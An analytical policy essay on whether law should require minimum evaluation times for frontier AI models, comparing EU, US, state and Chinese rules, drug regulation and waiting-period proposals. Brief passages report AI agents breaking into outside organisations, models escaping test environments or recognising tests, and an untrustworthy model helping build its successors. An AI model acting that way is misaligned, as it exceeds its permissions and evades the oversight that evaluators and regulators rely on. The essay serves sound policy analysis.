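The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, says they went to more than 30 recipients on 1 September. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable, because his firm represents AI providers in their dealings with the AI Office. Developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their obligations.

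*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that on 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, warned that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, listed external evaluation among the subjects of its requests. *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), which relies on a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic because it found the documents they had volunteered insufficient.

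Those two requests concerned the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke into outside organisations. The incidents raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment (Euronews, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Lawyers disagree about how far the Act reaches (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). If the narrower reading is right, the AI Office may have little say over how long a company tests a model before using it internally.

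By early December the Commission had announced no fine or recall over the length of an evaluation. On 24 November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) was still describing questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. The published testing windows for models released after GPT-5 were all shorter than 20 business days, but that alone doesn't prove that a developer departed from the code. The developer could argue that the new model was similar to an old one or that the method needed little time.

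### The evaluators' own standard

AEF-1, which the AI Evaluator Forum drew up in 2025, sets out conditions for outside evaluations. According to the wording miclchen quotes, evaluators often need at least 20 business days to carry out the stages of an evaluation of "substantially novel systems".

AEF-1 makes a narrower claim than the European code, which treats 20 business days as suitable for most risks and methods. AEF-1 ties the figure to how new the system is. Suppose a developer releases a model with a new design in January and a slightly improved version in March. AEF-1's figure clearly fits the January model but might not fit the March one. Under the code, the March model could also need 20 business days unless it met the conditions for a similarly safe model or the developer could reuse its earlier assessment.

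AEF-1 does not legally bind developers, but it gives evaluators a published figure to cite when a developer offers them less time. An evaluator can decline the work or state in its report that the time was too short. Either response is risky for an evaluator that depends on the same developer for access to the next model.

The shared figure does not independently confirm that 20 business days is the right length. The code and AEF-1 appeared in the same year, and neither passage reports an experiment comparing 20 days with 10 or 40.

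### The American 30 days

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, directing federal agencies to design a voluntary framework for frontier models. The deadline was 1 August, according to Latham & Watkins' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). Under the Federal Register text, the framework would let a developer give the government access to a model "for a period of up to 30 days" before its planned release to other trusted partners.

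The words "up to" make this a limit rather than a minimum test time. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to its trusted partners on 1 September. If it gives the government access on 2 August, the government has 30 days. If it waits until 25 August, the government has seven, which the framework also allows. Under a 30-day minimum, a developer that gave access on 25 August would have to make its partners wait until 24 September.

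The order also doesn't require the government to complete any particular test during those days, and a developer may release the model even if the work is unfinished. The framework covers only models that the director of the National Security Agency designates based on a classified assessment of their hacking abilities, so a model that is dangerous only because of its knowledge of biology might never be covered.

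The period ends with the release to trusted partners, not to the public. The government's head start over them is limited to 30 days, but the order gives no length for the stage in which those partners have the model. More than 30 days could therefore pass between the government's first access and a public launch.

A company faces no penalty for staying out of the framework. But it might be at a disadvantage in seeking government contracts or trying to become a trusted partner, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access*, an analysis from the law firm Skadden. They advise developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the full 30 days. If most companies allow that long, the limit could become the usual length.

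An earlier draft reportedly allowed up to 90 days. According to the lobbying firm BGR (2026), Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. BGR calls the final order a scaled-back version, while Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, calls the two nearly identical. These descriptions could both be fair if the main change was to the number of days. Cutting the limit from 90 days to 30 shortened the longest head start the government could have, but it didn't reduce the guaranteed testing time, because "up to" sets no minimum.

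Thirty calendar days contain between 20 and 22 weekdays. The longest access period in the American order is therefore about as long as the shortest evaluation that the European code suggests for most risks.

The unpublished version that the administration finalised in August may contain firmer terms, such as a deadline for participating developers to hand over their models. Outsiders can't check its terms or whether developers have kept to them.

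### Agreements and requests

CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, made its first two agreements with developers in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release, but the announcement did not specify how long that access would last. CAISI's one-week windows for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were therefore arrangements with Anthropic for those models and do not establish a requirement for every developer.

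The government has had a clearer effect on release dates by asking for delays directly. At the government's request, OpenAI began previewing GPT-5.6 to selected partners on 26 June 2026. The wide release followed in July, at most five weeks later. The framework didn't exist yet, and OpenAI had no published timetable for when the wait would end.

This was closer to a waiting period than a minimum test time, because it restricted who could use the model without specifying any tests. The selected partners were already using the model. OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but two weeks earlier the government had placed export controls on two Anthropic models. OpenAI therefore had good reason to think that refusing might lead to something worse.

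US officials have also reportedly asked for American agencies to test models before the UK's AISI does. Testing in Britain is voluntary too, so AISI has no guaranteed testing period. When the release date is fixed, going second can leave AISI with less time. For example, if a developer allowed 35 days for all government testing and the American agencies used 30, AISI would have five. The two governments could avoid this by testing at the same time, if the developer could support both teams.

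### American state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. They must also publish a report on each new frontier model before or when they deploy it. The report must summarise their risk assessments and describe the role of any outside evaluators. The law sets no minimum testing time and doesn't require developers to hire an outside evaluator.

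SB 53 could still make a testing period binding on a company that committed to one. A large developer that breaks its own published framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If its framework promised outside evaluators 20 business days, California could penalise it for giving them ten. A company that promises no particular length avoids this risk, which gives cautious companies a reason to keep their promises vague. A company can also amend its framework, but it must publish and justify any material change within 30 days.

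New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). California allows 15 days for most such reports. These deadlines start after an incident, so they don't give evaluators any time before release.

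Illinois has gone further on outside scrutiny with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could check whether a company followed its testing procedures over the past year, but the audits are not tied to launches. A company that releases a model every ten weeks would launch about five between audits.

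Congress could override some of these laws. A bipartisan discussion draft from June 2026 would temporarily suspend certain state AI laws, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). A Senate bill introduced in September would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, and Mills reports that it would allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day.

### Chinese review before release

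China requires a security assessment and a filing with the internet regulator for public generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Under filing rules from 2022, the regulator has 30 working days to act once a company has submitted a complete file. This deadline limits the length of the review and does not set a minimum time for testing. The regulator can refuse an incomplete file and give its reasons, so a company that submits weak evidence may wait much longer.

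China's 2024 technical standard TC260-003 also specified an amount of testing instead of a length of time. It called for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Human reviewers had to check the model's answers to a random sample of at least 1,000 of them, and at least 90 per cent of those answers had to be acceptable. At two minutes an answer, the sample would take one reviewer about 33 hours, or ten reviewers an afternoon.

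The standard is closer to aviation's 150-hour engine test than the European guideline is, because it specifies what testers must do. But its questions are mainly about prohibited content, such as material that threatens the state or discriminates against people. A company could pass without learning whether its model can hack a network or carry out a long task without supervision.

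## Should the law require a minimum evaluation time for AI?

The law should probably require a minimum evaluation time for the most capable new models, but only if it also requires the evaluator to finish a list of tests. Without the list, the law would guarantee only that the developer waits. The minimum time is needed because a list alone gives everyone involved a reason to prefer quick tests when a launch date is close.

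A minimum test time is different from a waiting period, although both are measured in days. A minimum test time requires someone to examine the model for at least the stated time to find faults. A waiting period is meant to slow things down. It bars the developer from putting the model to a given use until the period ends, whether or not anyone examines the model.

### The case for a common minimum

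The best argument for a legal minimum is that cautious companies would lose less time to their competitors. Suppose company A finishes a model on 1 June and company B finishes one on 10 June. If only A tests for 28 days, it releases on 29 June, 19 days after B. If both must test for 28 days, A releases on 29 June and B on 8 July, so A keeps its nine-day lead. In terms of the race model, the rule removes one way to gain a lead by reducing safety, although companies could still reduce safety in other ways.

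Anthropic's own conduct suggests that companies will accept more delay under a common rule than they will take on alone. Amodei wants the law to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days on one use of new models, but Anthropic has adopted only 14. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) objects in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a company on course for catastrophe should take any chance to delay it, whatever its rivals do. Even if he is right about the ethics, the gap between 14 days and 60 is some evidence that competition shortens the delay a company will accept. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports that both Anthropic and OpenAI have acknowledged this effect.

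A national law can cover what foreign rivals sell in the country, but not what they sell or use at home. How much this matters depends on whether the delays add up. A four-week test before public release delays each release by four weeks, but the developer can keep training its next model during the test, so its tenth release would be four weeks late, not forty.

Competition with China is therefore a weaker objection to a few weeks of testing than to a long pause. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, yet he asks for mandatory testing. Mowshowitz agrees with him that the United States has a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is less confident about the lead, but he is discussing a much longer delay than a few weeks. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace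 the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he thinks that very low risk would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and so would probably need an international agreement.

A minimum would also help evaluators, who now risk losing access to the next model if they ask for more time with the current one. But it wouldn't stop a developer from hiring a more lenient evaluator. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, a set of proposals for legislators, Anthropic (2026) calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies rate evaluators. The agencies could then assign highly rated ones to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

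There may not be enough evaluators. Anthropic acknowledges that no mature system of independent evaluation exists yet, and would give developers six months after a law passes before independent evaluation became mandatory. If the only qualified evaluator could handle two models at a time and four developers finished in the same week, two of them would wait an extra four weeks for reasons unrelated to safety. A law that set a minimum evaluation time would also need to fund evaluators or provide government staff to do the work.

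Guaranteed time would let evaluators plan studies with several rounds, which they can't safely start if access might end after a week. Some studies would still take too long. The Hong trial of laboratory beginners needed 39 days of sessions, and a minimum long enough for such a trial would delay every model for one test. Evaluators could instead run the trial on an earlier checkpoint or on the previous model. The new model would probably help beginners at least as much, so a worrying result would still apply to it.

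Developers might also treat the minimum as the normal length. A company that now allows four weeks for evaluation could cut that to three if the law required only three. Aviation's 150-hour minimum hasn't had this effect, since even the 737-7 flew more than four times as long, but Boeing also had a long list of other requirements to meet. An AI law that set only a minimum time would give developers no legal reason to exceed it.

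Anthropic's framework sets no minimum number of days, so developers have no minimum to treat as a target. An agency could find a violation if an evaluator lacked "sufficient time and/or access" to do the work properly. It could then seek fines or stop the developer from deploying further models until it fixed the violation. But an evaluator would have to complain about its own client, and the agency would usually decide after the model was in use. A law could set a minimum number of days and also require more when an evaluator gives good reasons.

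### Evidence from drug regulation

Drug regulators' experience is relevant to writing an AI rule because they have used both minimum amounts of testing and time limits on review. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees towards the cost of reviews by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and in return the agency has worked to deadlines, generally six months for priority drugs and ten or twelve for others. These deadlines do not set a minimum review time.

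*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The drugs approved just before a deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later receiving the most serious kind of warning. The first figure is very uncertain because withdrawals are rare, and it could plausibly be anywhere from 1.3 to 27.8.

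FDA staff disputed the result. They reported errors in the study's data and found no statistically significant link when they ran the analysis on the agency's own records. A 2012 study by Carpenter and other colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline. Haste may not be the whole explanation, because difficult drugs could take longer to review and so end up near the deadline anyway. The evidence supports some caution about deadlines, but not a precise estimate of the harm they do.

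This matters for AI because a minimum would probably bring demands for a maximum, since developers would want assurance that an evaluator couldn't delay a product indefinitely. The riskiest maximum would be one that ended in automatic permission to release, because an evaluator who had doubts on the last day couldn't act on them. It would be safer to send unfinished tests to a government agency, which would have to give reasons for extending or ending the period.

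Legislators could look at guideline E1 (1994) from the ICH, the international body that harmonises drug rules, as an example of a well-explained minimum. The guideline covers drugs for long-term treatment of non-life-threatening conditions and suggests that about 1,500 people take a drug before approval, including 300 to 600 for six months and at least 100 for a year. It justifies the figure of 100 by explaining that if none of those patients has a particular serious reaction within the year, the true rate is probably no higher than 3 per cent.

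Nobody has published a comparable reason for aviation's 150 hours or the 20 business days in the European code. Under the ICH figures, a company also can't replace long exposure with more people. Giving a drug to 1,200 patients for one month produces as many patient-months as giving it to 100 patients for a year, but it can't reveal a side effect that takes eight months to appear.

### Four ways to write a minimum

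The law could set a minimum in calendar days, evaluators' working hours or hours of realistic operation, or it could require specific tests without setting a minimum time. A hypothetical model release shows how differently these rules would work.

Suppose a developer gives an outside evaluator a finished model and plans to release it ten working days later. The evaluator assigns six people full time and starts ten tests at once. Eight are familiar automated tests, which the evaluator finishes on day 6. A study of long tasks takes 15 days because each of its three rounds depends on the one before. A trial with human beginners takes 40 days.

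The last two columns of the table show what happens if the evaluator can't start for the first eight days because the model's interface is broken.

| Rule | Requirement | Release | Tests finished | Release after broken start | Tests finished after broken start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No minimum | – | Day 10 | 8 | Day 10 | 0 |
| Calendar days | 20 business days | Day 20 | 9 | Day 20 | 8 |
| Evaluators' working hours | 960 hours | Day 20 | 9 | Day 28 | 9 |
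| Realistic operation | 10,000 hours | Day 10 | 8 | Day 10 | 0 |
| Required list | All ten tests | Day 40 | 10 | Day 48 | 10 |

Calendar days are the easiest to check, but they can pass without useful testing. After the broken start, the developer still releases on day 20, and the evaluator has to drop its study of long tasks. Smaller versions of this problem have already happened. METR waited five days for OpenAI's answers about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, then had to rerun tests because of a possible bug. A calendar rule works better if the clock starts only when the evaluator confirms that the model works, and pauses whenever access fails.

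A rule based on working hours accounts for lost days automatically, provided that idle time doesn't count. However, the length of the evaluation would depend on the size of the team. Twelve people would reach 960 hours on day 10, before the study of long tasks was finished, while two people would need 60 days. The rule would give developers a reason to choose an evaluator with a large staff, even if the extra staff had little to do. Hours are also easy to pad and hard for an outsider to audit.

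A rule requiring a minimum number of hours of realistic operation would follow aviation's function and reliability testing. For AI, this rule would barely constrain developers unless the law also limited how many copies of the model count. The developer in the example could run 500 copies at once for 20 hours each and reach 10,000 hours in less than a day. If the law instead required 20 copies to run for 500 hours each, the total would be the same, but testing would take almost three weeks. The longer runs would be a better test for faults that build up slowly, for example in a model that keeps a memory of its earlier work.

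By the arithmetic behind the ICH guideline, 10,000 hours of testing without a serious failure means only that the true rate is probably below one in about 3,300 hours. If the public then used the model for 100 million hours a day, that rate would still allow 30,000 serious failures a day. The test hours also have to resemble ordinary use, and models can often recognise a test. Developers can make tests harder to recognise by having the new model write the next reply in real past conversations, with the users' identities removed. This works less well for long tasks in which the model uses tools.

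Joey KL, a contributor to the forum LessWrong, suggests adding gradual deployment as a further layer of assurance, because tests in real settings are more informative. A short limited release might be the closest AI equivalent to function and reliability flying, although it would expose the model's first users to whatever it does, whereas function and reliability flights don't carry airline passengers.

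The required list is the only rule in the example that gets all ten tests finished, but it is also the slowest. How well it works depends on who writes the list. Dropping the beginners' trial would let the developer release on day 15, and also dropping the study of long tasks would let it release on day 6. In aviation, the FAA has to accept the plan before the tests begin. An AI law would need an agency or an independent evaluator to do the same. Even a good list covers only dangers that somebody has thought of, and an evaluator who finished it early might have no time to investigate anything odd.

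For this reason, I would not choose any of the four on its own.

A law could require nine of the tests and at least 20 business days of working access. It could let the developer run the beginners' trial earlier, on a previous checkpoint. The evaluator would finish the nine tests on day 15, leaving five days to check strange results. After the broken start, the release would move to day 28.

Any fixed minimum will become outdated, because models are taking on longer tasks, which lengthens some tests, while automation shortens others. Legislators could let an agency adjust the minimum each year within a range set by law, say from 10 to 60 business days. Without the lower limit, the agency could come under pressure to cut the minimum to almost nothing before an important launch.

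### Proposals for testing and for waiting

Amodei has called for mandatory testing since June 2026, but he has not asked for a minimum number of days. That month he called for qualified third parties to test models for risks from hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. According to The Decoder, he cited the FAA as an example to follow and wanted a government agency to be able to block or withdraw dangerous models. The Associated Press reported that in November he again called for "rigorous, mandatory testing" by government agencies or organisations they license.

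His separate proposal for a waiting period would bar a company, for perhaps 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve its successors. An agency could lengthen the period substantially. The aim is to prevent runaway recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build better models without human understanding or control.

Anthropic's voluntary version of a minimum evaluation time lasts 14 days from the end of training and covers each model that advances the frontier. According to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei calls it an experiment that may grow longer. The promise covers only research aimed at making future models more capable, so Anthropic could keep it without running any tests in those 14 days, and could also sell the model during that time.

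In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (writing as annawang, 2026) proposes a rule under which a developer would file a checkpoint's hash with an auditor, and could then use the checkpoint only for safety testing for a fixed number of days. This period would start at 10 days and might rise to 90. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from the model's exact weights, so if the developer later swapped in a different model, its hash would not match the one on file.

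Wang would let the developer keep training the checkpoint during the wait. She argues that if the wait blocked training too, developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Research ideas would also pile up and could produce a sudden jump once training resumed.

In *If it's not safe for the public*, Jacob Brinton would replace the fixed period with a condition that companies use only publicly released models for their internal research. He wants the public to be able to see what the companies have. On its own, this rule would give companies another reason to release quickly, because any delay in release would also delay their research. It would work better alongside mandatory tests before release.

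| Proposal | Length | What the developer may not do | Testing required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, testing | None given | Deploy a model that the agency blocks | Yes |
| Amodei, waiting | 60 to 90 days at first | Use the model to improve later ones | No |
| Anthropic's experiment | 14 days | Use the model to improve later ones | No |
| Wang | 10 days, perhaps rising to 90 | Use the checkpoint internally, except for safety testing | Yes |
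| Brinton | Until public release | Use the model for internal research | No |

Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic", according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. Some critics suspect his motives. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, wrote of an earlier Amodei essay that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat", protecting Anthropic's position. A rule that applied to every small company would deserve that criticism, but Anthropic's framework would spare most newcomers. It would cover only developers that train very large models and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on research. A company just above the threshold might still find a month without revenue harder to bear than Anthropic would.

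Other critics think the proposals are too weak. Lifland supports mandatory testing and calls the waiting period promising, but wants it to be longer. He also prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research.

### How much would a waiting period slow AI?

In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They used the AI Futures Project's latest model of how AI research speeds up as AI does more of it.

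The delay is fairly short because staff continue their research during the wait with the best model they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly worse. But the delay is longer than the wait because research goes more slowly with that model, so the next model also arrives later, and the lost time builds up.

A much simpler model than theirs shows the mechanism. Suppose research moves at a speed proportional to the ability of the AI that assists it. Without a wait, ability grows at a rate g. With a wait of length w, the growth rate settles at a lower value, r, where

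r = g × e^(−r × w)

If g is 3 a year, ability grows about 20-fold in 12 months without a wait. A 60-day wait lowers r to about 2.1 a year, so the same growth takes about 17 months, roughly 150 days longer. A 14-day wait adds about 40 days. These delays are close to Gould and Bostock's results partly by luck, since the value of g is invented, but the pattern is the same.

Other estimates use different milestones and assumptions:

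| Estimate | Milestone | 14-day wait | Longer wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days | 126 days (60-day wait) |
| Lifland | AI fully automates AI research | About 2 weeks | About 2 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Lifland | AI can do nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months (60 to 90 days) |
| Häggström | Six more generations of Claude | 84 days | – |

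Häggström multiplied 14 days by six and assumed that no progress would happen during the waits. He meant this assumption to be generous, and the other estimates suggest that it was. Lifland's figures are medians with wide uncertainty. For the longer wait, he also made the generous assumption that the rule began in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Lifland's estimates roughly agree with Gould and Bostock's, but this isn't independent confirmation because both sets come from the AI Futures Project's modelling.

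The uncertainty in each milestone's date is much larger than these delays. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) changed one assumption in a variant of the same model, about how quickly AI gets better at judging whether research results have real value. This moved the date at which AI surpasses top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. The 20-month shift is five times the delay from a 60-day wait.

Gould and Bostock conclude that the proposed wait would not provide the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. In his essay that month, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he argued for slower progress so that risk prevention could keep up. Four months would help only if companies used them well. Evaluators could do a lot of testing in a 60-day wait, but a law that sets only a waiting period doesn't require the developer to give them access.

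### When the clock starts and what restarts it

A minimum test period should start before a developer uses a new model for ordinary internal work. A test that starts just before public release is too late to prevent harm from internal use or stolen weights, two dangers that METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) stresses.

Delaying only the public release could make matters worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay from the AI Futures Project, argues that this widens the gap between the models companies use and those the public can see. Anthropic began using Mythos internally on 24 February 2026 and still hadn't released it to the public four months later. According to the essay, an untrustworthy model could help build its successors during such a gap, while outsiders knew little about its capabilities. The essay acknowledges that delay probably reduces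 misuse in the short term, but questions whether the benefit lasts.

If the minimum period starts earlier and staff can't use a model for research while evaluators test it, the delays build up as Gould and Bostock describe. Twenty business days are about 28 calendar days, so the effect would probably fall between their estimates for 14 and 60 days. That seems acceptable if it means a model is tested before staff use it to help build the next one. However, the total delay would be more than four weeks, which weakens the earlier reply about foreign rivals.

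Before the minimum evaluation time begins, the evaluator should confirm that the model works, that it is close to the version the developer intends to use, and that the developer has filed the model's hash. Once the developer has completed the minimum, it shouldn't have to repeat the full test for public release. It would need only a shorter test of the finished safeguards, which often don't exist when internal use begins.

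Developers change models often, so the law also has to define which changes require a new evaluation period. Anthropic's framework would require a developer to publish a new system card if a model was materially more capable than any it had deployed before, or had materially weaker safeguards than a comparable earlier model. The same test would be suitable for evaluation time, although the framework doesn't use it that way. Giving a model new powers, such as unrestricted internet access, should also count, since this can make the same weights more dangerous.

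Each updated model should be compared with the last model that completed a full evaluation. Suppose a gain of five points on an agreed scale requires a new minimum evaluation period, and a developer makes three updates of three points each. If the evaluator compares each update only with the one before, no update requires a new evaluation, although the model gains nine points in total. The second update does require one if the evaluator compares it with the last fully evaluated model, because the gain is then six points. Wang's proposal uses this kind of comparison and would penalise a developer that wrongly claimed its model wasn't covered.

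Emergency fixes need a faster route. In *The Freeze Paradox*, a talk at QCon San Francisco (2026), two Netflix staff warned that when a company freezes all software changes, it delays security patches too. The delayed changes go live together when the freeze ends, which creates a new risk. A testing rule that treated every change alike would have the same effect.

A developer should always be free to withdraw a model or restrict its use immediately. It should also be able to add a safeguard before the evaluator tests it, as long as the model's weights stay the same. Retraining is riskier because it can change behaviour that nobody meant to change. For retrained models, Wang would let the auditor approve one named checkpoint for use against one specific incident. A standards body or the legislature would then confirm or revoke the approval.

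Suppose users discover on a Friday how to get a model to give instructions for making a biological weapon. The developer blocks the method that evening with a new filter and has a retrained model ready the next Wednesday. The auditor approves the retrained model for temporary use, and the ordinary 20-day test begins. If the evaluator finds that the retrained model is much better at hacking than the old one, the developer can go back to the old model and keep the filter.
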